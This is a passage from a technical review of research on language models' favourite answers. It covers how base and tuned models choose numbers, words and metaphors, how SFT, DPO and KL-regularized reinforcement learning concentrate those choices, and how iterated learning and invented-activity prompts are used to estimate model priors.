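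This is the most direct evidence so far that models agree more than people in longer answers, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, and longer answers may be more alike because they cover more of the obvious points. Davey and colleagues checked whether length explained the gap when they compared a model with itself, and the gap remained. They did not repeat this check when they compared different models, and they used only one type of embedding for that comparison. They also had only about three human answers per request.

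Embeddings also measure only some of what people notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people judge how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The judgements correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and at 0.61 with a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence. Across 18 models and 25 measures, embeddings made different models look most alike. The models differed much more in their wording and in how they opened and closed their answers. This fits the one-word tests, where models share many favourites but can still be identified by their less common choices.

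Whether models are becoming more alike over time also depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to compare three years of models and found that the variety of their answers had fallen. Qiu and colleagues studied 15 open models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that the distance between different models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, but rose by almost 10% when measured by matching sentences. Repetition within a single model increased on most of their measures.

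In the census, later models from the six largest families gave slightly more conventional answers, but the trend was no longer clear once Parikh separated small models from large ones. Most GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases followed the trend. Claude releases did too until the fifth generation, when several models, including Fable 5, gave less conventional answers.

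## Which stage of training fixes the choice

The one-word census suggested that most of a model's favourite answers already exist in the base model and that SFT strengthens them. Researchers can test this for other choices by comparing checkpoints in the same way. If the answers change at one stage, that stage probably produced the preference, provided the earlier checkpoint was really answering the question.

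### Getting a base model to answer

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three base models answered multiple-choice questions about values, and each picked option 1 at least 94.9% of the time. The researchers excluded these answers because the base models had never learned the answer format. Comparing them with the tuned models' answers would have made it look as if training had caused a very large change in values.

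A prompt can help a base model give a valid answer if that answer would naturally complete it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) ended the prompt for base models with "My choice is Letter:". Even with this ending, the largest base model matched people's answers about as poorly as a uniform guess would, possibly because it favoured certain positions in the list.

In his study of "random" numbers, Ansari gave base models two worked examples before the question and started the tuned models' answers with "Answer: ", so that both had to write a number at the same point. He also measured the total probability each model gave to valid numbers and excluded every model below 10%. Without this check, the base version of Mistral 7B would have appeared to choose most evenly among the numbers, even though it gave a valid number only 2.7% of the time.

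A prompt that makes a base model answer can also affect which answer it gives. The researcher is then comparing an assistant with a base model in just one of many possible contexts, and much of the disagreement about where preferences come from depends on which context the researcher chooses.

### Selection from the base model's patterns

Samanta and colleagues use random digits as evidence of selection by SFT, but generating these was only one of their 15 tasks, which also included rolling a die and picking a prime number under 50. They tested OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B. At every training stage, they collected 2,000 valid answers per task for each of the 100 lead-in phrases.

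They then looked for the base model's "seed", the one of its 100 distributions that was closest on average to the distributions after SFT. To check how well the seed matched, they calculated

*r* = (largest distance from the seed to any SFT distribution) / (largest distance from the seed to any base distribution)

where distance is the mean squared difference between two distributions. The ratio dropped sharply at SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved the answers slightly away from the seed's exact shape but concentrated them on its most likely options. The options that made up 90% of the seed held 1.43 times as much probability in the final OLMo 2 model as in the base model, and 1.28 times as much in Tülu 3. This did not happen for numbers from 1 to 500. For colour names and metaphors about time, the 100 phrases did not yield a seed at all.

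A low ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the seed after seeing the result of SFT. Even if the base distributions had nothing to do with that result, the closest of 100 would probably be much closer to it than the most distant. Samanta and colleagues also found a seed for Tülu 3 among the distributions of OLMo 2's base model, which they take as a sign that different models share seeds. It could equally mean that, with 100 phrases, at least one will produce a match for almost any result. A stricter test would be to choose the phrase on one task, such as picking numbers from 1 to 50, and check whether it also predicts the result of SFT on the others.

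Fortier and colleagues changed the training data instead. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general requests and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a ...", none about the five topics they later tested. In further runs they added one metaphor per topic, using either the model's favourite image or a deliberately implausible one from food, such as "time is a sandwich". The table shows how often the favourite image appeared in 100 new metaphors after they trained all of the model's parameters.

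| Topic and favourite image | No example for the topic | One example with the favourite | One example with food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The model had favourites without seeing an example for the topic, and one matching example usually made them much stronger. Training on a food image made the favourites less common, but the food images never appeared in the answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one.

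Their follow-up shows that this conclusion is too strong. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times among roughly a thousand examples, the model learned to use it. The SFT data for a commercial assistant can contain millions of examples, so an idea could easily occur often enough to become a new favourite. An unusual but sensible image might also need fewer repetitions than the sandwich metaphor did.

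Fortier and colleagues also got strong preferences from base models without any further training. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. After a plain prompt, its metaphors were much more varied. The favourite metaphor after the assistant-like opening matched the favourite after SFT for only two of the five topics. For language, it was "bridge" before SFT and "map" after. The share of "river" answers also depended on the examples in the prompt. It was 82% after three well-known metaphors and 27% after three less conventional ones.

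### Number habits that appear after tuning

Ansari's results are harder to explain as selection. He compared 15 base models of up to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions, calculating the probability each model gave to every number in a range. He measured unevenness by the share of the probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, this share was higher in the tuned model in all 15 pairs. The smallest increase was from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, because the tuned model gave 17 practically all of the probability.

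He also compared the probability of certain groups of numbers with their probability if all numbers were equally likely. In the table, 1 means no preference. The figures are medians over 16 base models and 33 tests of tuned models. He tested most of the tuned models in two formats.

| Numbers | Base, 1–30 | Tuned, 1–30 | Base, 1–100 | Tuned, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
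| Multiples of 10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

(The two lower rows leave out the first and last numbers.)

The base models already tended to avoid the first and last numbers, and the tuned models almost never chose them. The base models showed no general avoidance of multiples of 10, but the tuned models hardly ever chose those either. Some of this difference follows from the concentration of probability, since a model that gives 17 a probability of 98% has only 2% left for all other numbers. Ansari removed each model's favourite number before comparing odd and even numbers, but didn't do so for multiples of 10. Concentration alone doesn't explain, however, why the tuned models avoided multiples of 10 more than other multiples of 5.

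The favourite number also changed. Over the range from 1 to 30, only three of the 15 pairs had the same favourite before and after tuning. Randomly shuffling the tuned models' favourites among the base models would produce about 3.5 matches on average, so a model's own base version predicted its favourite no better than another model's did. Many of the base models had no strong favourite, but even a fairly strong one could disappear. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 18%, more than five times the share it would get if all 30 numbers were equally likely. The tuned version gave 99% to 15 and almost nothing to 17.

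Ansari suggests that people's habits may have entered the models through post-training data. Psychologists have proposed that people who want a number to look spontaneous avoid even numbers and the ends of the range. Tuned models clearly avoid the ends, and most prefer odd numbers when choosing from 1 to 100, but the psychologists' account does not cover round numbers. Ansari did not test his suggestion because, he writes, developers have not published the post-training data for any of these models. However, the data for one of them, OLMo 2, is public, so a researcher could count the "random" numbers in its SFT answers and see whether they avoid multiples of 10.

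### Whether the two results conflict

The studies overlap more than their conclusions suggest, because Ansari's sample also includes OLMo 2 7B and the base model of Tülu 3. With his prompt, OLMo 2's base version gave almost equal probability to each number from 1 to 30, and the most likely number, 19, had a probability of only 4.5%. But a base model's answers vary greatly with the opening phrase, so a single prompt can only show that a habit is absent in that context. Ansari's worked examples, where the answers were 4 and 9, may have encouraged an even spread by making the text look like a list of varied random numbers.

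So both results can be true. Tuning may select a pattern that the base model produces in some contexts, even if the context the researcher chose doesn't indicate which one. But this makes the selection theory hard to test, because a base model can probably produce almost any distribution with a suitable prompt, including one that avoids round numbers. Finding a match afterwards is therefore weak evidence. A better test would be to predict the selected pattern in advance, which Samanta and colleagues name as a goal for future work. They could already use their data to check whether any of their 100 base distributions for numbers from 0 to 100 avoids multiples of 10.

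The tasks also differ in how much relevant text base training provides. English contains many sentences that compare time to a river, and a model can learn from them which image is usual. It contains far fewer examples of someone choosing a random number from 1 to 30. In Ansari's data, base and tuned models agree when the range is small and the choice is familiar. For example, when the range was 1 to 10, 7 was the most common choice for 11 of the 16 base models and in 28 of the 33 tests of tuned models.

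### How rewards can produce a single favourite

Reinforcement learning usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is often the model after SFT or DPO. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse what a model would look like if this training worked perfectly. The training maximises

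average reward − *β* × *D*(new model, starting model)

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model gives answer *y* the probability

*P*(*y*) ∝ *P*₀(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*)

where *P*₀ is the starting model's probability and *R* is the reward. For two answers, this becomes

new log-odds = old log-odds + (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / *β*

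If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their odds stay the same. For example, if the starting model outputs "oak" ten times as often as "elm" and both count as correct, it will still do so after perfect training, whatever the value of *β*. The penalty preserves the starting model's preference between them, so it can't restore variety that an earlier stage removed.

Unequal rewards have a large effect when *β* is small. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, or about 10^43. Elm would overtake oak if its reward were higher by just 0.0023 (0.001 times the natural logarithm of 10). With such a weak penalty, if a judge scores one valid answer slightly higher than the others, that answer could become practically the only one, even if the starting model rarely gave it. This would produce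 the pattern in Ansari's data, where answers become concentrated on a favourite that the base model doesn't predict.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for either answer. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. Under the formula, however, the odds should not have changed, and the formula can't explain the runs that ended with 2. The training process probably contributed. If a model produces more 2s early on, by chance, it is rewarded for 2 more often and becomes more likely to repeat it.

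*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only limits. It proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that rare correct answers earn more. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards of good answers to cancel the starting model's preferences. With this change, many runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

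The collapse was much less clear in a more realistic experiment. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' requests with a reward model, a program that scores answers. On a separate set of creative questions, the model averaged 4.01 distinct answers before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after it, depending on the algorithm. With standard errors of about 0.25, these differences could easily be due to chance. However, the starting model had already been trained as an assistant, which may have removed much of its variety.

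### Familiar text and favourite words

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who judge answers favour familiar text. They model the reward as

*R*(*y*) = true quality + *α* log *P*₀(*y*) + noise

where *P*₀ is now the base model's probability, which they use as a measure of how typical a text is. A positive *α* means that judges prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Inserting this reward into the formula for the best possible model gives, for answers of equal quality,

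*P*(*y*) ∝ *P*₀(*y*)^*γ*, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Training on such judgements therefore multiplies every log-odds by *γ*, which has the same effect as sampling at temperature 1/*γ*. If the base model prefers "river" to "thief" by 60% to 40% and *γ* is 5, the preference becomes 88% to 12%.

To estimate *α*, they compared 6,874 pairs of answers that human judges had rated equally correct. The more typical answer tended to receive a higher score for helpfulness, with an *α* of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. But two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so part of this preference may reflect quality.

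The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for *γ*, because it is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an *α* of 0.57 for the per-token average corresponds to only 0.0057 in the formula. If *β* is 0.1, *γ* is then 1.06 instead of 6.7, so the bias would barely sharpen the distribution.

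Sharpening can also only strengthen the base model's favourite, not replace it. This fits Parikh's census, in which SFT mostly strengthened the base models' existing favourites, but it doesn't fit Gemma 3's number choices. The 4-billion-parameter base model gave 5 about twice the probability of 17, so no value of *γ* could make 17 near-certain. Nor could sharpening make a model avoid multiples of 10 if the base model chose them as often as other numbers. Something else must have favoured particular answers, such as examples in the SFT data or a reward for those answers.

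To recover variety, Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, much as Mozo Quesada and colleagues did with character names. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the variety therefore survives post-training but doesn't appear when the model gives a single answer.

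Judges may also like particular words, which could explain why assistants overuse "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that a tuned Llama model uses more than its base version. They then imitated the feedback process by asking people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. People systematically preferred the versions with them. Human feedback could therefore cause the overuse, but comparing the base and tuned models doesn't show that it did, because the tuned model also went through SFT.

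A liking for "delve" is different from a liking for familiar text, because "delve" is a rare word. In the reward formula, this liking would act as a small bonus for one option. With *β* at 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 multiplies the word's odds by about seven. The people who give feedback may also like words that annoy the model's users.

Human judges can't be the direct cause in every model. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 consist of an answer from Qwen3 32B and one from a much smaller model, and no judge chose between them. DPO on such pairs would promote whatever the larger model says more often than the smaller one, whether or not any person likes it.

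### SFT or preference optimisation

A preference that is already strong after SFT cannot come from the reward formula or the judges' taste, because SFT uses no reward. A model that fitted its SFT data perfectly would give each answer to a request as often as that answer follows the request in the data. If another assistant wrote the answers, the model would pick up that assistant's favourites. Judges may have shaped those favourites, so SFT could transmit an effect of preference training done on a different model.

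How much variety disappears at SFT depends on the model and the measure. Fortier and colleagues gave four models the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and used embeddings to calculate the average similarity between each model's answers.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
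| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that the answers are already very similar after SFT and that later stages add only a little. The requests with the most uniform answers after SFT mostly remained the most uniform at later stages. The results for OLMo 3 support this conclusion better than those for Tülu 3. After SFT, the answers of Tülu 3 8B were only about as similar as the answers with different ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues compared. If the two sets of figures are comparable, most of this model's convergence came with DPO. The table also has no figures for the base models, because they don't reliably answer such requests, so it doesn't show how much similarity SFT added.

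In the census, by contrast, Tülu 3 8B's one-word answers moved towards those of other models at SFT and slightly away from them at DPO. The two results are compatible, because a model's answers can become more repetitive while becoming less like those of other models. "Loss of variety" can mean more repetition within one model or more similarity between models, so studies may find it at different stages depending on which they measure.

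*How Language Models Learn Taste* finds that DPO affects choices between brands. Across 26 product categories, models tend to give one brand when asked to name one and a different brand when asked to recommend one. The researchers measured how far asking for a recommendation shifts the odds from the named brand to the recommended one. The shift was present in every base model and grew at DPO in all three sets of checkpoints, although it also grew a lot at SFT in OLMo 3.1 32B. The recommended brand was the base model's second choice in only two or three of the 26 categories, so DPO was not simply promoting that second choice.

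Tuned models do not always have too little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of models' answers with that of a target set of texts, and reports that some models' answers are more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. Post-training therefore does not automatically produce a narrow set of favourites, and researchers have to look at what each stage's data rewards or repeats.

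## Estimating a prior when the training data are closed

Parikh traced "serendipity" to a possible source by searching OLMo's training data. Outsiders can't search the training data of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or retrain these models on edited text, but two other methods need only a model's answers. Iterated learning estimates a model's prior by repeatedly giving it new data based on its last guess. The other method uses a prompt that describes an invented activity and states how common each amount of it is, so the prompt supplies the relevant frequencies.

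### How iterated learning works

Iterated learning began as a way to simulate how a language changes when each generation learns it from the one before. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners in such a chain are Bayesian and share a prior, what they learn eventually reflects that prior, whatever the first learner saw. Psychologists then used these chains to measure people's expectations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes one experiment in which people had to learn how one quantity depended on another. Their chains settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relation they started from.

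Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, replaced the generations of people with repeated requests to one model. Each round has two steps:

1. The model receives some data and makes an inference. For example, it reads a man's current age and predicts the age at which he will die.
2. A program generates new data from that inference, using a rule the researcher has chosen. Here it picks a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and this age goes into the next prompt.

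An example with two options shows why the chain settles on the prior. Suppose a model's prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The data consist of one signal, either x or y, and x has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability for A after each signal is

*P*(A | x) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.824

*P*(A | y) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.438

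If the model has just answered A, the program sends x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2. The chance that the next answer is also A is therefore 0.8 × 0.824 + 0.2 × 0.438 = 0.746. After an answer of B, the chance of moving to A is 0.4 × 0.824 + 0.6 × 0.438 = 0.592. The share *p* of chains at A stops changing when

*p* = 0.746*p* + 0.592(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.7, the prior. A chain that starts at B has a 59% chance of being at A after one round, 68% after two and almost 70% after three.

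The same reasoning works for any number of options. If the answers across many chains already follow the prior, the program will generate each piece of data exactly as often as the model expects to see it. Averaging the model's inferences over that data gives back the prior:

Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*), summed over all possible data *d*

where *h* is any one hypothesis. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. It requires the model to give each answer as often as its Bayesian probability implies, and the program's rule to match the model's own assumptions about how the data arise. The chain must also be able to get from any option to any other, and it must run long enough.

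### The priors estimated for GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4 with 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1. They chose tasks that psychologists had already given to people. Six were about everyday quantities: men's lifespans, films' earnings and running times, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. The most common values in GPT-4's final answers matched the most common values in people's answers. The distributions differed most for pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths made all these comparisons by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs.

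A more demanding test used a story about proteins that switch genes on or off. Zhu and Griffiths estimated GPT-4's prior for how strongly these proteins act, then checked how well a Bayesian model with this prior predicted GPT-4's answers to further questions. For proteins that switch genes on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, but a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, did almost as well at 0.85. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 with the estimated prior and 0.72 with the flat prior, although the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. The estimated prior therefore added little, and this was the only task in which they checked a prior against new answers.

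They also estimated priors for events that GPT-4 usually declined to predict. The median dates were 2042 for AI that surpasses humans, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

Some chains may not have converged. Film earnings took an estimated 11 of the 12 rounds to converge and poem lengths took 10, so a small error in either estimate could mean the chains stopped too early. For coin flips, the estimate was a single round, although Zhu and Griffiths describe the answers as moving gradually towards the extremes. This mismatch probably arose because they checked convergence with the Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. The coin chains started with 30%, 50% or 70% heads and spread towards both ends, so the test could easily have missed the change.

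### A false prior about coins

In the coin task, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The program then used that prediction to generate ten new flips for the next round. By the last round, most predictions were close to 0 or 100. Taken as GPT-4's prior, these predictions give most weight to coins that land on the same side nearly every time. Psychologists had found a similar pattern in chains of predictions made by people.

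*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model with no expectations about coins would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model just repeats the observed share, so that 7 heads in 10 flips lead it to predict 70 in 100. The next ten flips might give 6 heads or 8, and the prediction changes to match. Eventually the program produces 0 or 10 heads, and from then on the result never changes. These random changes average out to zero, so a chain that starts with 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending at all heads and a 70% chance of ending at all tails. The researcher would see predictions clustered at both extremes and mistake them for a prior.

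The starting point affects the result for a model that repeats what it sees, but not for a Bayesian one whose chains have settled. Cui and Yu therefore ran the coin task on six models with different starting points. For GPT-4o mini, the share of chains that ended at all heads closely followed the starting share, as expected if the model repeats what it sees. Two Claude models settled around 50% heads from every start, and Llama-3.1-70B settled at low values. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads because it tended not to predict zero heads, so its chains could leave zero heads but not all heads. Gemma-2-2B showed the opposite pattern. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so the explanation for its result is likely but unconfirmed.

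GPT-4o's result also shows that a chain can stop depending on its starting point without converging to a prior. In the two-option example, a model that always gives the more probable answer would answer A after x and B after y. The chain would then settle at 0.667 from any start, for any prior between 0.33 and 0.75. With a prior above 0.75, the model would always answer A and the estimate would be 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 would give an estimate of 0.79, so even moderate sharpening of the answers distorts the result.

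In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar distributions from every starting age. Cui and Yu take this as evidence that the models sample their answers. But the program picks the ages at random, so a model that always gave the same answer for a given age would also produce varied lifespans, and their distribution could also stop depending on the starting age. The result shows that the models weren't just repeating the age they were given.

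Conversely, a Bayesian chain can depend on its starting point if it converges slowly. Suppose x has a probability of 0.99 under A and 0.01 under B. Each signal then almost determines the answer, so the model usually repeats its last one. After 12 rounds, 56% of the initial gap from the prior would remain. Longer chains would reveal this, because a difference caused by slow convergence shrinks with more rounds.

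### Departures from the Bayesian assumptions

Post-training makes the answers less likely to be proper samples. Ansari's tuned models often put nearly all of the probability on one number, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a similar failure to post-training. This is a serious problem for iterated learning, because the method is most needed for closed assistants, which have been post-trained.

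The models' inferences may not be Bayesian. A Bayesian learner's forecast should stay the same on average when it receives its own predictions as new observations. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property in three experiments and found violations. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. A chain can still settle if the learner isn't Bayesian, so a stable result doesn't confirm that the learner is Bayesian.

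The researcher's rule for generating data can also introduce an error. *PriorProbe* (2026) makes this point about experiments with people, and the lifespan task shows how it could affect a model. Suppose half of all men die at 40 and half at 80. If a model that has learned these figures is asked about a random 30-year-old, it should answer 40 half the time and 80 half the time. But the theory behind the chain requires it to answer 40 two thirds of the time, because the program picks the age evenly from a man's whole life, which makes any particular age under 40 twice as likely for a man who dies at 40. If the model gives each answer half the time, the chain settles on 80 in two thirds of cases, although the true share is half. The estimated dates for future events depend on a similar rule. For AI that surpasses humans, the rule treated human-level AI as equally likely to arrive in any year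 between 2024 and the predicted date.

Even a correct estimate of a prior doesn't show where the prior came from. GPT-4's prior over lifespans presumably comes from text about how long people live, so the estimate may just summarise frequencies in the training data. The method also can't separate what a model learned in pretraining from what post-training added. Researchers need checkpoints or an edited corpus to do that.

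### Stating the frequencies and the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, avoided the problem of unknown training frequencies by inventing a hobby called "glubbing". An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), reports a preliminary check in which GPT-4 was asked for the average time people spend glubbing each week. It answered zero, so it had no existing figure to use.

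The researchers then gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades for more hours, while another warned of health risks and gave better grades for fewer hours. The researchers asked for either the average or a single number, such as the first that came to mind, and repeated each request 100 times. If GPT-4 followed only the stated frequencies, its chosen numbers should average about 45 in both versions.

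The averages GPT-4 reported were close to 45, but the numbers it chose moved towards the better grades. Across ten wordings of the request, they were about 2 hours above the reported average when more was better and 3 hours below it when less was better. The shifts remained (2.8 hours up and 2.1 down) in a wording that included an instruction to make sure the number followed the distribution. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 interpreted the request as asking for a recommendation. A general tendency to choose numbers such as 42 can't explain the result, because it would affect both versions the same way.

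Sivaprasad and colleagues also changed the stated mean:

| Mean of the stated hours | Average choice, more is better | Average choice, less is better |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 46 | 31 |
| 145 | 152 | 143 |
| 245 | 261 | 241 |
| 345 | 361 | 344 |
| 445 | 489 | 442 |
| 545 | 549 | 514 |

GPT-4's choices followed the stated frequencies closely, and the ideal moved them in the expected direction every time, but the size of the shift was irregular. At a mean of 445, it was 44 upwards and 3 downwards, while at 545 it was 4 upwards and 31 downwards. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the ideal's influence than for its strength.

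The effect also appeared with ten other invented words, such as "blorfing", and with five different benefits, such as better sleep or creativity. The published means and standard deviations are identical for two of those benefits, but the significance levels differ, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

The design comes from an experiment by Bear and colleagues, in which 1,200 people read about a similar invented activity. Their choices also moved towards the ideal, and the best description of them was

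*P*(*x*) ∝ *f*(*x*) e^(*v*(*x*))

where *f* is how common a number is and *v* is how good it is. If A is stated to be 70% of cases and B 30%, but B's value is higher by 1, the formula predicts that people choose A only 46% of the time. The formula has the same form as the one for perfect reinforcement learning, with stated frequencies in place of the starting model and values in place of rewards.

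GPT-4 fits this formula less well than the similar shifts suggest. If value rises steadily with each hour, the formula shifts a bell curve without narrowing it. The hours listed in the published "more is better" prompt have a standard deviation of about 14, but GPT-4's choices had a standard deviation of only 6 when the prompt described glubbing as good for fitness. Its answers stayed near the middle of the list, with a small shift towards the ideal, so they weren't samples from the stated distribution, even after adjusting for value.

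### Real quantities and their ideals

For real quantities, Sivaprasad and colleagues had to rely on the model's own account of what was average and what was ideal. They asked GPT-4 about 500 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate requests, it gave the average, the ideal and a plain answer to how many hours a person watches. For the 444 quantities with usable answers and different values for the average and the ideal, the plain answer was on the ideal side of the average 304 times, or 68%. They also tested base models and their tuned versions:

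| Model | Base, on the ideal side | Tuned, on the ideal side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama-3 70B | 73% | 78% |

The base models already had most of the tendency, and tuning increased it, much as SFT strengthened existing favourites in Parikh's census. But this experiment can't show that ideals caused the tendency, because the distributions are unknown and often lopsided. Suppose eight drivers in ten get no parking tickets in a year and the other two get ten each. The average is two, but the typical driver gets none. A model that always described the typical driver would answer zero, which is also the ideal, so the test would count its answer as a pull towards the ideal. The same problem affects a test in which GPT-4, playing a doctor, estimated recovery times. Its estimate was on the ideal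 side of the average for 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, but a few very long recoveries probably raise the average above the typical time.

Glubbing avoids this problem because its distribution is symmetrical. For real quantities, a researcher could separately examine those whose ideal is above the average, such as hours of exercise. A long upper tail would usually put the typical value below the average, so a shift towards the ideal would be harder to explain without an effect of value. But text about exercise may mention the recommended amount more often than the actual one, in which case an apparent ideal would be a frequency echo. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' own summary, lists the source of the ideals as an open question.

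Sivaprasad and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's ideals differ from people's, because its shifts for about 40 everyday quantities had a correlation of −0.02 with those in a human study. But the GPT-4 data are poor. When asked for the first number that came to mind, the model gave an average of 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day. At temperature 0, all 40 of its answers were between 2 and 4, whatever the question. GPT-4 probably responded to the request for a spontaneous number and ignored the quantity, so the comparison shows little about its ideals.

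The same approach could measure a prior about words without running a chain. A researcher could tell a model that, among 100 speakers of an invented dialect, 50 say "pepulativity" and 50 say "pepulativeness", and ask it to use the noun in a sentence. Because the stated evidence is balanced, any preference that remained after changing the wording and the order of the two forms would be a prior. The researcher could then vary the numbers until the model chose each form equally often. If it did so when 70 speakers said "pepulativity" and 30 said "pepulativeness", its prior would favour "pepulativeness" by log-odds of about 0.85, provided the model gives the stated frequencies their full weight. The researcher could check this by measuring how the model's choices change with the stated numbers.

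## When a regular choice counts as a preference

If a model keeps writing "pepulativeness" when half of the speakers say "pepulativity", it has a preference in the sense used so far. In everyday language the word usually means more. Research on language models uses it in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence:

- An uneven distribution means that a model gives some valid answers more often than others in a given context. One request and enough samples can show it.
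- A stable ranking means that the model orders the options the same way when the wording, the format or the position of the options changes. The order should also contain no cycles, such as 17 over 15, 15 over 23 and 23 over 17.
- A guiding state is something inside the model that favours an outcome and affects what the model does in other situations, or when the outcome has a cost.

The experiments on words, names and numbers clearly show uneven distributions, but their evidence for stable rankings is mixed. The models that Parikh retested kept most of their favourites, although the retest used the same wording. Most of the concentrated answers that Vo and colleagues found did not persist when the scenario changed.

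Blumer and colleagues found some more consistent tendencies. Averaged over all orders and wordings, each of the five models they tested chose the larger of two numbers 70–79% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured city names from mythology and disfavoured names from chess strategy under nearly every wording. But the wording changed the strength of all 21 preferences they examined in this way by more than chance would, and it sometimes reversed the direction.

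A ranking can also be stable without following any principle. As a check, Blumer and colleagues ranked the numbers at random and used that ranking to decide every comparison. In one of three such rankings, smaller numbers won 59% of the time. But chance is unlikely to explain a stronger tendency in the same direction across five models.

None of these experiments tested for a guiding state, because the favourite answer never had a downside. Adding a downside would not be enough by itself. Suppose a prompt says that a charity will lose $10 if the model answers 17. A model that still answers 17 may have a strong preference for the number, or it may not take the charity into account. Varying the amount would be more informative. If the model gives up 17 when the charity would lose $1,000 but keeps it when the loss is one cent, the strength of its preference can be measured against the charity's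 loss.

### Coherent rankings and changing formats

The boldest claims about language models' preferences concern outcomes in the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer A or B, and they saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome *x* an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*²:

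*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

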